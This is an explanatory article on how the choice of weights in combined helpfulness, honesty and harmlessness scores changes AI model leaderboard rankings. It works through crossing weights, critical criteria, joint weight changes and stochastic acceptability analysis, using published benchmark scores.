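# Sensitivity of Model Rankings to the Weights in Combined Safety and Helpfulness Scores

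## How weights enter a combined score

Many leaderboards for AI language models rank models by a single number, which usually combines several measurements. An evaluator might test how helpful a model is, how honest it is and how reliably it avoids harm, then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Because the evaluator chooses the weights, a second evaluator with other priorities could rank the same models differently from the same scores. In a sensitivity test, an evaluator changes the weights and checks which parts of the ranking stay the same.

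Each quality that the evaluator scores separately is a criterion. The weighted total is the combined score.

### Why evaluators combine scores

Combined scores are older than language models. International bodies use them to rank countries on competitiveness, innovation or sustainability, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects the arguments for and against them. A single figure is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, and it helps the public and the press follow a complicated subject. It can also disguise a serious failing in one area, and its weights can become a matter of political dispute. The handbook describes a disagreement between "aggregators", who think a single summary figure is worth having, and "non-aggregators", who find the weighting arbitrary and would publish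 only the separate indicators. It leaves the disagreement open, and its main requirement is that whoever builds such a score do so transparently.

AI evaluators give much the same reason for combining scores. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a language model for content safety, describes its combined scores as concise summaries for comparing models and says readers should consider them alongside the separate results.

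### The weighted sum

For a model with scores s₁ to sₙ on n criteria, the combined score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The first condition means that a better score on a criterion can never lower the total. The second makes the total an average, so it always lies between the model's lowest and highest criterion scores.

Suppose model A scores 90 on helpfulness and 60 on harmlessness, and model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights of 0.5, A's combined score is 75 and B's is 72.5. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, A gets 66 and B gets 74, so B ranks higher even though neither model has changed.

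Because the combined score is a weighted sum, anyone can recalculate it with different weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run an online store, puts weights of 0.7 on business results, 0.2 on reliability and 0.1 on continuity, and acknowledges that these weights "encode a judgment about what matters in store operation". It also points out that the average combined score under any other weights follows exactly from the average component scores, so a reader with the table of those scores can try any weighting without running the models again.

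The sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, and changing the weights does not prevent this. In the OECD handbook's example, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 ties with a country that scores 6 on everything, although their conditions clearly differ. Other formulas limit how far strengths can offset weaknesses. *Position* (2026) reranked 22 models on a public leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, with a rule that gives low scores more influence than the mean does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place to twelfth because its strength elsewhere no longer offset a low score in mathematics.

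A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its criterion. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows this with an index that combines national income and protected species, where switching from total income to income per head changes the weight that income needs. All the model scores in the worked example below are percentages, so if one criterion has twice the weight of the other, a gain of one percentage point on it makes up for a loss of two on the other.

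### Equal weights are a choice

The OECD handbook treats a plain average as a choice of weights. An average of n criteria is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1/n, so a point on each criterion is worth the same. Equal weights may reflect the evaluator's considered view, or they may disguise the lack of any basis for different ones.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives two small examples from rubric grading, in which a grader checks an answer against a list of criteria. In the first, one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because several minor criteria together outweigh the essential one. In the second, three criteria overlap, so an answer gets credit three times for one recommendation and outscores a more informative answer.

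The effect of equal weights also depends on how the evaluator groups the tests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 language models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. It sorts the tests into nine "services", such as Hallucination and Jailbreak Robustness, and the services into three broad groups. The overall score is the plain average of the nine service scores. The safety and reliability group has four services, security and robustness has three, and privacy and fairness has two, so the groups have weights of about 44, 33 and 22 percent. Averaging over the groups instead would have given each a third.

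The way tests are grouped within categories also affects their weights. Hallucination averages seven tests, so each carries 1/63 of the overall score. Robustness to unfamiliar styles of text has only one test, which carries 1/9, seven times as much. That ratio would be hard to defend on its merits. Deniz and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform average assumes every service is equally important, and they also reranked their leading models under other weights.

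### The worked example

Three of the nine *aiXamine* services can stand in for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives the scores of four models, where higher is better. The last column is calculated from the published scores, with a weight of one third on each criterion.

| Model | Helpfulness (Over Refusal) | Honesty (Hallucination) | Harmlessness (Jailbreak Robustness) | Combined score, equal weights |
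|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.2 | 87.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 | 80.8 | 98.5 | 87.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.6 | 71.5 | 99.5 | 83.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.4 | 82.7 | 70.3 | 82.47 |

The paper's tables shorten the names of the first, second and fourth models to "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3", but its appendix lists the versions tested, which are the smaller and cheaper members of those families. Deniz and colleagues ran these three proprietary models in November and December 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. *StoreBench*, from October 2026, already lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5. The numbers here illustrate a method and don't show which model is best today.

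GPT-5 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 0.13 points. The harmlessness score averages results from three kinds of attack. In one of them, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get it past the tested model's defences. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96 on PAIR, and the two models would have tied if it had scored 1.2 points higher.

The models also differ more on harmlessness, where their four scores span 29.2 points, than on helpfulness (14.8) or honesty (12.4). With equal weights, harmlessness therefore has more influence on this particular ranking than either of the other criteria.

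Each score covers only part of the quality it stands for. Over Refusal measures only whether a model is willing to answer harmless prompts, including ones that look dangerous, so a model could answer them all badly and still score 100. The Hallucination tests check factual accuracy, consistency across repeated answers and faithfulness to a supplied text. Honesty is broader than this, because a model can know the facts and still mislead a user.

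Harmlessness is the most doubtful of the three. Jailbreak Robustness tests resistance to deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards. An evaluator could just as well have picked Safety Alignment, another *aiXamine* service, which ranks the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B, first of the four on jailbreaks, comes last on Safety Alignment with 85.6, while the other three score between 93 and 97. Harm benchmarks disagree in general. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared several of them and found average unsafe scores from 0.20 on JailbreakBench to 0.97 on ForbiddenQuestions, whose scorer appears to treat almost any real answer as unsafe. It concludes that such scores do not measure one shared kind of safety. A test of the weights cannot correct for these disagreements because it takes the scores as given.

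### Weight space

The weight space is the set of all permissible weightings. With two criteria it is a line segment, because the first weight fixes the second. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses five points on this segment. Its grading instructions require the grader to choose the pair of helpfulness and harmlessness weights that suits the query, from (1.0, 0.0) for a completely harmless query, through (0.5, 0.5) for a grey area, to (0.0, 1.0).

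With three criteria, the weight space is a triangle. Each point in it is a set of weights, such as 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.3 for honesty and 0.5 for harmlessness, and produces a ranking. At each corner one criterion has all the weight, along each edge one criterion has none, and at the centre the weights are equal. Few people would defend giving one criterion all the weight. Deciding which part of the triangle is plausible takes separate arguments, but some facts about a ranking hold at every point.

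### Models that no weights can put first

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. No weights can put the dominated model ahead of the other, because each term in its weighted sum is at most equal to the matching term in the other model's sum.

Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, ties for third place on the full nine-service leaderboard. It scores 85.3, 75.7 and 73.6 on the three criteria used here, and GPT-5 mini beats it on all of them, so no weighting of these criteria alone could rank Gemma4-31B above GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini would no longer dominate it if Fairness & Bias were added as a fourth criterion, because Gemma4-31B has the best score of the leading models on that service.

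Deniz and colleagues did their own reweighting of the 15 models with the highest overall scores, four of which are in the table above. A calculation from the published scores shows that none of the other 11 can come first on these three criteria, whatever the weights, and that eight of them are dominated outright.

The remaining three are Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. No single model dominates any of them, but each is dominated by a mixture of two others. For example, a hypothetical model whose scores were nine tenths GPT-5 mini's and one tenth Gemini 3 Flash's would have 88.55, 83.78 and 88.21, which is higher than Grok 4 (88.3, 66.0, 73.2) and Grok 4.1 (88.2, 66.1, 78.1) on every criterion. Because the combined score is a weighted sum, the hypothetical model's total is always the same nine-to-one mixture of the two real models' totals, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.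 Either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash therefore ranks above both Groks at any weights.

A mixture of one fifth Claude Haiku 4.5 and four fifths Qwen3.5-27B also scores slightly higher than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on all three measures, with 80.14, 73.36 and 99.30 against 79.0, 73.1 and 99.2.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B can never rank first, but at equal weights its combined score of 83.77 is third among the 15 models, just above Qwen3.5-27B, which can rank first. Dropping the 11 models that can never rank first is therefore safe only for questions about first place.

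Each of the four models in the table comes first somewhere in the triangle. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Flash has the best helpfulness score, GPT-5 mini the best honesty score and Qwen3.5-27B the best harmlessness score, so each leads at the corner where that score gets all the weight. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't have the best score on any of the three, but it comes first with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, scoring 88.33 to GPT-5 mini's 87.62.

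The list of possible winners also depends on which models are compared. Gemma3-27B, an older model outside the 15, scores 94.6 on Over Refusal, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash. If it were included, it would rank first when helpfulness had more than about 99 percent of the weight.

### Comparing two rankings

A change of weights can move many models at once, and it helps to have one number for how much the order has changed. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number that they put in opposite orders, and n the number of models, then in the absence of ties

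τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Changing the relative weights of helpfulness and harmlessness can reverse the whole ranking of the four models in the table. On helpfulness alone, the order is Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-27B. On harmlessness alone, the order is reversed, so tau between the two is −1. The equal-weight order agrees with each of them on three of the six pairs of models and disagrees on the other three, so its tau with each is 0.

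Tau counts every pair of models equally, regardless of their positions in the ranking. If GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 swapped places and nothing else moved, tau among the four models would be 0.67. Among 15 models, which form 105 pairs, the same swap would leave tau at 0.98, even though the top-ranked model had changed.

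## Changing one weight at a time

In a one-at-a-time test, the evaluator changes one weight, rescales the others so that all the weights still add up to 1, and notes where the ranking changes. Two models change places only at weights where their combined scores are equal. The evaluator can find those weights with simple arithmetic, most easily when there are only two criteria.

### Crossing weights

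Suppose model A is more helpful than model B by a points, and B is more harmless than A by b points. Let w be the weight on harmlessness, so that helpfulness has a weight of 1 − w. A's advantage is then worth (1 − w)a in the combined score and B's is worth wb. The models tie when these are equal, which happens at

w = a / (a + b)

Models A and B tie at the crossing weight, which equals the helpfulness gap divided by the sum of the helpfulness and safety gaps. A ranks higher below this weight, and B ranks higher above it. If one model is better on both criteria, it dominates the other and they have no crossing weight.

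GPT-5 mini scores 5.6 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on helpfulness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 8.3 points higher on harmlessness. Their crossing weight on harmlessness is 5.6 / 13.9, or 0.403, at which both have a combined score of 88.83.

A crossing weight also implies an exchange rate between the two scores. At a weight of 0.403, one point of harmlessness is worth 5.6 / 8.3, or about 0.67, points of helpfulness. An evaluator who thinks a point of harmlessness is worth more than that should prefer Claude Haiku 4.5. Many people will find this rate easier to judge than whether harmlessness should get 40 percent of the weight.

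### Who leads where

With two criteria, each model's combined score is a straight line when plotted against w, and the leader at any weight is the model with the highest line. The lecture notes *Decision Making Methods* (Babeș-Bolyai University, 2019) recommend simple graphs of these lines to show a user how sensitive a ranking is.

The leaders can also be found without a graph. At w = 0, the most helpful model, Gemini 3 Flash, leads. Its score equals that of GPT-5 mini at w = 0.246, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.300 and Qwen3.5-27B at 0.336. GPT-5 mini takes the lead at 0.246 because that is the lowest of the three weights. Repeating this step for each new leader shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 takes over at 0.403 and Qwen3.5-27B at 0.730.

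The four models form six pairs, and the two scores in each pair cross at one weight. These six crossing weights divide the segment into seven parts, each with a different ranking. All the figures below are calculated from the scores that Deniz and colleagues published.

| Weight on harmlessness | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.246 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
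| 0.246 to 0.300 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
| 0.300 to 0.336 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
| 0.336 to 0.403 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 0.403 to 0.472 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 0.472 to 0.730 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
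| Above 0.730 | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |

Adding the other 16 models from the paper's main table would not change the leaders, except for a tie when helpfulness has all the weight.

Claude Haiku 4.5 leads at equal weights, and its lead is fairly secure. The weight on harmlessness would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.403 or rise to 0.730 before another model took first place. Second place is much less secure, since GPT-5 mini overtakes Qwen3.5-27B when the weight falls to 0.472. Qwen3.5-27B leads only if a point of harmlessness is worth more than 2.7 points of helpfulness.

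Some evaluators try a series of weights instead of solving for the crossings. *Multi Criteria Decision Making (MCDM) for Small Sets of Alternatives*, a textbook chapter with program code, varies one weight from 0.30 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05. Such a grid is easy to program but can miss an order that holds only over a short interval. In the table, the order between 0.300 and 0.336 falls between two grid points. At 0.30, Gemini 3 Flash is still ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.01 points, and by 0.35 it has dropped to last. Solving for the crossings takes one division per pair of models and finds every change in order.

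### Three or more criteria

With more than two criteria, the evaluator has to decide what happens to the other weights when one changes. The usual rule keeps them in the same proportions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.2, the other two split the remaining 0.8 in a 3:2 ratio and become 0.48 and 0.32.

This rule reduces the problem to two criteria again. The first is the criterion under test. The second is the model's rest score, which is the average of its scores on all the other criteria, weighted in their current proportions.

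1. Rank the models at the current weights.
2. Choose one criterion and calculate every model's rest score.
3. For each pair of models, divide the gap in rest scores by the sum of that gap and the gap on the chosen criterion. If one model is ahead on both, the pair doesn't cross.
4. Find the nearest crossing weights above and below the current weight. For a question about first place, only pairs that include the leader matter.
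5. Repeat for each of the other criteria, starting from the original weights each time.

In the worked example with equal weights on three criteria, a model's rest score for harmlessness is the average of its helpfulness and honesty scores. GPT-5 mini's rest score is 85.9 and Claude Haiku 4.5's is 81.55, so GPT-5 mini leads by 4.35. Claude Haiku 4.5 leads by 8.3 on harmlessness, so the crossing weight is 4.35 / (4.35 + 8.3), or 0.344. The next table gives the leaders for all three criteria, calculated from the published scores.

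| Weight that changes | Leader as that weight rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 0.317, GPT-5 mini up to 0.619, then Gemini 3 Flash |
| Honesty | Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 0.303, then GPT-5 mini |
| Harmlessness | Gemini 3 Flash up to 0.118, GPT-5 mini up to 0.344, Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 0.857, then Qwen3.5-27B |

With equal weights, GPT-5 mini narrowly leads Claude Haiku 4.5. It loses that lead if the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.333 to 0.344, the weight on helpfulness falls to 0.317, or the weight on honesty falls to 0.303. Any argument for a harmlessness weight of 0.333 would probably also allow 0.344, so the order of these two models depends on the evaluator's choice of equal weights.

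The other two models rank first only after much larger changes to the weights. Gemini 3 Flash needs the helpfulness weight to rise to 0.619 or the harmlessness weight to fall to 0.118, and Qwen3.5-27B needs a harmlessness weight of 0.857. Simply calling the ranking "sensitive to the weights" would hide that only two models are close competitors for first place.

### The most critical criterion

The method has a longer history in operations research, where analysts use weighted sums to choose between sites, suppliers or projects. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods*, set out a procedure for testing both the weights and the scores. They define the "most critical" criterion as the one whose weight needs the smallest change to alter the ranking.

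Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, describe an earlier method, from 1990, that calculated how strongly the final scores respond to changes in the inputs. Scores can respond strongly without any two options changing places, because both options may move in the same direction or start far apart. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez looked directly for changes in rank, which are what readers of a ranking care about.

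Their definition of the critical criterion has several versions. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to software for the analytic hierarchy process (a method that derives weights from pairwise judgements), explains two of them. The "absolute-top" critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change to alter which option ranks first, while the "absolute-any" critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change to alter any position in the ranking. Two other versions measure the change as a percentage of the criterion's current weight.

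Starting from equal weights in the worked example, harmlessness is the most critical criterion for first place. Its weight has to change by only 1.1 percentage points to change the top-ranked model, compared with 1.6 for helpfulness and 3.0 for honesty. These changes are 3.2, 4.9 and 9.0 percent of the current weight. Harmlessness is also the most critical criterion for any position, because no smaller weight change swaps another pair of models. The smallest change that alters the order below first place is a drop in the harmlessness weight to 0.308, which moves Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Qwen3.5-27B into third place.

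The top-rank and any-rank versions can give very different margins. When the score combines only helpfulness and harmlessness, equal weights are 2.8 percentage points from the nearest change in any position but 9.7 points from a change in the top model. An evaluator who publishes a full ranking should report both margins, while someone who only wants to pick one model needs the top-rank margin.

BPMSG's own example, a choice between houses, shows how to read such a margin. The weight of the criterion "neighbourhood" would have to fall by 8 points from 18.8 percent before the second house overtook the first. BPMSG calls this result stable because it puts the uncertainty in that weight at about 1.4 points either way. The same 8-point margin would mean little if reasonable people disagreed about the weight by 20 points.

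#### Why the heaviest criterion may not be critical

A criterion's weight determines how much each point on it adds to a model's total. Whether changing that weight reverses the order of two models depends on how close their totals are and how much their scores on that criterion differ. The criterion with the most weight therefore may not matter most to the ranking.

If the evaluator changes one weight and leaves the others alone, the change needed for a tie is the difference in combined scores divided by the difference on that criterion. GPT-5 mini leads Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.133 at equal weights, and dividing this by the harmlessness gap of 8.3 gives an increase of 0.016 in the harmlessness weight. The weights now add up to 1.016, and dividing them all by that total brings the harmlessness weight to the same 0.344 as before. Rescaling doesn't affect the order of the models, which depends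 only on the ratios between the weights. It does change the reported margin from 1.6 percentage points to 1.1, so a report should state which it uses.

The criterion's current weight enters that division only through the totals. An example in Triantaphyllou and colleagues' survey shows the consequence, using four criteria with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25. The best option has a combined score of 22.0, and another has 21.5. The crossing weights in the table are calculated from these two options' scores.

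| Current weight | Leader's score | Other option's score | Crossing weight | Change in percentage points | Change relative to current weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 25 | 0.226 | +2.6 | 13% |
| 0.15 | 30 | 20 | 0.105 | −4.5 | 30% |
| 0.40 | 20 | 15 | 0.333 | −6.7 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 30 | None below 1 | None | None |

The criterion with a weight of 0.20 is the most critical for this pair because the two options differ on it by 15 points. The heaviest criterion has twice the weight, but its weight would have to change by more than twice as much to reverse the ranking. The options score the same on the criterion with a weight of 0.25, so changing that weight cannot put the second option ahead.

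The table also shows that altering the ranking takes a smaller change in percentage points for the lightest criterion than for the heaviest, but a larger change as a share of the criterion's own weight. It therefore matters whether changes are absolute or relative. Relative changes suit an evaluator who thinks the weights are right to within, say, 20 percent, while absolute changes suit one who divided 100 points among the criteria and might have given five of them to a different criterion.

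The same reasoning applies to AI benchmarks. If all the leading models score between 97 and 99 on a harmlessness test, changing the test's weight might hardly affect their ranking, even if it makes up half the combined score. A lightly weighted test on which the top two models differ by 30 points would deserve more attention.

### What the test misses

Changing one factor at a time is the most common form of sensitivity analysis in many fields, and statisticians have long criticised it. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric argument against it that they hoped modellers would find conclusive.

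If each factor can vary over a fixed range, the possible combinations form a square for two factors, a cube for three and a higher-dimensional cube for more. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one factor at a time stays within the largest ball that fits inside. With two factors, the ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of the square, and with three it fills 52 percent of the cube. The share falls quickly as factors are added, because most of a high-dimensional cube lies near its corners, where several factors are far from their central values at once. Saltelli (2016) wrote in a plain-language summary that with ten factors, the usual test leaves 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored.

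This figure doesn't apply exactly to weights. Because weights must add up to 1, only eight of the nine can vary freely, and the weight space isn't a cube. For eight independent factors, the unexplored share would be 98.4 percent, which gives a rough idea of the problem for a nine-part leaderboard. This calculation is generous because it counts the whole ball as explored, although the analyst has looked only along a few lines through it. In the triangle of the worked example, the test follows three lines, each from a corner through the centre to the middle of the opposite edge.

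A weighted sum, however, is much simpler than most of the models Saltelli and Annoni had in mind. IEEE's *Sensitivity analysis*, a reference article, notes that one-at-a-time tests work when a model is linear or nearly so, and can be badly misleading when it isn't. A combined score is exactly linear in the weights. If a model leads at two weight vectors, it also leads at every mixture of them, because its margin over each rival at the mixture is the same mixture of its margins at the two vectors.

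The test therefore establishes GPT-5 mini's lead beyond the three lines it follows. GPT-5 mini leads along a segment of each line, and on the honesty line this segment reaches the corner. Joining the six end points of these segments encloses about 17 percent of the triangle, and GPT-5 mini must lead everywhere inside. It may or may not lead outside that area.

Even when the score is linear, the main weakness of changing one weight at a time is that two changes can together reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. The full *aiXamine* leaderboard, for example, gives each of its nine services a weight of 0.111, and GPT-5 mini leads Gemini 3 Flash by 81.8 to 80.6. Suppose an evaluator would accept any weight within five percentage points of 0.111, or roughly 0.061 to 0.161.

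GPT-5 mini stays in first place when any single weight changes within these limits. Based on the published scores, the smallest single change that would displace it is a cut in the Jailbreak Robustness weight to 0.052. Raising a single weight would displace it only if that weight more than doubled. But if the evaluator moves five points of weight from Jailbreak Robustness to Fairness & Bias, both weights stay within the limits and Gemini 3 Flash leads by 80.9 to 80.8. GPT-5 mini is much better on jailbreaks and Gemini 3 Flash is better on fairness, so both changes favor Gemini 3 Flash. The one-at-a-time test weakens this effect because it spreads the weight taken from Jailbreak Robustness over all eight other services, including some on which GPT-5 mini is ahead.

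An evaluator who ran only that test could truthfully report that varying any one weight within the accepted range doesn't change the leader. Many readers would wrongly conclude that no acceptable combination of weights changes the leader.

### The smallest change that unseats the leader

A better test is to find the smallest change in the weights, in any combination, that puts another model first. Mareschal and Wolters (1995) proposed this test for multi-criteria decision making (MCDM) in *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive MCDM methods*. They computed the change by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints.

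In the terms used here, the program looks for new weights v₁ to vₙ that make the total change

|v₁ − w₁| + |v₂ − w₂| + … + |vₙ − wₙ|

as small as possible. The new weights can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the chosen model's combined score must be at least as high as every other model's. Absolute values aren't linear, but the standard way round this is to write each change as an increase minus a decrease, neither of them negative, and to minimise the sum of them all. Half the total change is the amount of weight that moves from some criteria to others. Running the program once for each rival and taking the smallest answer gives the leader's margin of safety.

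For two models, the smallest change in weights that produces a tie can be calculated by hand. It moves weight from the criterion on which the leader has its largest advantage to the one on which the rival has its largest. GPT-5 mini's largest advantage over Claude Haiku 4.5 is 5.6 points on helpfulness, and Claude Haiku 4.5's is 8.3 points on harmlessness. Moving one percentage point of weight from helpfulness to harmlessness therefore reduces GPT-5 mini's lead in the combined score by 0.139 points. The lead is only 0.133 points, so the models tie after a move of 0.96 percentage points, which gives weights of about 0.324 on helpfulness, 0.333 on honesty and 0.343 on harmlessness.

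The next table compares this with the one-at-a-time result for each of GPT-5 mini's rivals, starting from equal weights. The figures, calculated from the published scores, are the percentage points of weight that have to move.

| Model to put first | Best single change | Smallest joint change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1, to harmlessness from both others | 1.0, from helpfulness to harmlessness |
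| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.6, from harmlessness to both others | 18.4, from harmlessness to helpfulness |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.4, to harmlessness from both others | 39.6, to harmlessness, with 33.3 from honesty and 6.3 from helpfulness |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the joint test and the single-weight test both give a margin of about one point. The results differ more for the other two. With more criteria, the difference can decide the verdict, as it did for the nine services, where the smallest change that unseats GPT-5 mini is 4.4 points when weights change jointly and 5.9 when only one changes.

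The solution also shows what priorities an evaluator would need to rank a model first. For Qwen3.5-27B, the program reduces honesty's weight to zero and gives 0.270 to helpfulness and 0.730 to harmlessness, which matches the crossing weight from the two-criterion case. An evaluator who wants honesty to count can add a minimum weight as a constraint. If every criterion must have a weight of at least 0.1, no solution exists, so Qwen3.5-27B can't rank first.

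Which change in weights is smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance between two sets of weights. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate the change on a few criteria. Mukhametzyanov and Pamučar (2018), in *A Sensitivity Analysis in MCDM Problems*, mention two alternatives from 1988, one based on least squares and the other on entropy, which find the closest weights at which two options tie. Least squares penalises large individual changes, so it spreads the change across more criteria. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, it raises the weight on harmlessness by 1.02 points and lowers the weights on helpfulness by 0.66 and honesty by 0.36. Least squares and the sum of absolute changes agree closely here, but they can differ more when there are many criteria, so a report should name the measure it used.

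Whatever the measure, the result is the distance to the nearest reversal, not how common reversals are farther away. One leading model might lose first place in a narrow region of weight space close to the current weights and keep it nearly everywhere else, while another with the same margin might lose it almost everywhere beyond that point.

### Where to start

With only two criteria, the one-at-a-time test covers the whole weight space, so the evaluator can use it to find every possible order. With three or more, it is still a sensible first step because it takes only a few divisions. For the nine services and the 15 leading models, checking first place means comparing GPT-5 mini with 14 rivals on nine criteria, or 126 short calculations that a spreadsheet can do at once.

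The test is conclusive when it finds a reversal at weights that a reasonable evaluator could choose. In the worked example, GPT-5 mini loses first place when the weight on harmlessness rises by about one percentage point, so it doesn't have a clear lead, and a more thorough search can't change that. If the test finds no reversal, the evaluator still has to check whether changing several weights together produces one.

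Changing one weight at a time also helps evaluators decide where to focus their effort. Triantaphyllou and colleagues recommend starting with rough estimates and then refining the inputs that turn out to be critical. For a leaderboard, this might mean consulting users about the one weight that could change which model ranks first, and leaving the rest as they are. Evaluators can refine the scores in the same way. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are so close at equal weights that testing them on more questions could be more useful than debating the weights.

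Single changes are also the easiest to explain. A hospital choosing a model may ask what happens if harmlessness counts for more, and a crossing weight is a direct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first once the weight on harmlessness rises above 0.344, and stays first until harmlessness has more than 85 percent of the weight.

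## Searching the whole space of weights

In the tests described so far, the evaluator starts from one set of weights and looks for changes that alter the ranking. The evaluator can instead measure the share of all possible weightings under which each model ranks first. This suits a public leaderboard, because the evaluator doesn't know its readers' priorities.

The usual method is stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), in which an analyst describes, for each option, the weights that would make it the best. In an ordinary weighted ranking, the analyst starts with a set of weights and uses them to find the best option.

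### How the method developed

Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, traces the idea to Charnetski's 1973 "comparative hypervolume criterion", which compares options by the volume of weight space that favours each.

Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed their version for groups of decision-makers who don't have to state their preferences. The analyst reports an acceptability index for each option, which measures how wide a range of priorities supports it, and a central weight vector, which represents the typical priorities that support it. The confidence factor measures whether the scores are accurate enough to support the choice.

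Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999) described an early application of this approach, to the expansion of Helsinki's cargo harbour, in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*. They could not use the decision-makers' preferences, so they described each plan by the typical weights that would lead to choosing it.

The 1998 method counted only first places. In *SMAA-2*, Lahdelma and Salminen (2001) extended it to every rank because the original, which they called "elitistic", could favour extreme options that lacked wide support. Counting lower ranks helps an analyst find good compromises.

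In an example from *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2013), the dean of a school must award a scholarship to one of eight students, using their marks in mathematics, physics and literature. Corrente and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of weights that agreed with two preferences the dean had stated, and ranked the students under each set with a method based on pairwise comparisons. One student came first under 53.6 percent of the sets but fell to between fourth and seventh place under 10.1 percent. Another came first under only 45.3 percent but never ranked below third. Their average ranks, calculated from the published shares, are almost the same at 1.84 and 1.83. A cautious dean could reasonably choose the second student because that student never ranked low, which a count of first places alone would not show.

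### The procedure

In most applications the analyst estimates the shares by simulation:

1. Draw a set of weights at random from the weight space.
2. Calculate every model's combined score with those weights.
3. Rank the models and store each one's position.
4. Store the weights under the name of the model that came first.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then count how often each model took each rank and average the weights stored under its name.

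The analyst needs to state the distribution from which the weights are drawn. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) describes the usual default when nobody has supplied preferences, which is to treat all weight vectors as equally likely. This uniform distribution is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution with concentration 1. The analyst can also restrict the draws or favour some weights, but this requires an argument about which weights are plausible.

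#### Drawing weights evenly

Drawing three random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum gives weights that don't cover the triangle evenly. Too many fall near the centre. One criterion has more than half of the weight in 75 percent of draws from a uniform sample, but in only 50 percent of draws with this method.

The standard correction is to take the negative natural logarithm of each random number before dividing by the sum. The logarithms turn the numbers into independent draws from an exponential distribution. Burkardt's *simplex integrals.f90* does this in a few lines of code. Suppose the random numbers for one draw of the weights are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.45. Their negative logarithms are 0.511, 1.609 and 0.799, which add up to 2.919, so the weights are 0.175, 0.551 and 0.274. If these are the weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-5 mini comes first with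 86.3, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 85.9, Gemini 3 Flash with 81.4 and Qwen3.5-27B with 80.6.

Tervonen describes another method that gives the same distribution. For n criteria, the analyst draws n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them together with 0 and 1, and uses the gaps between neighboring numbers as the weights. With three criteria and the random numbers 0.30 and 0.75, the weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

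#### How many draws

If a model's true share is p, the standard error of the estimate from N draws is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

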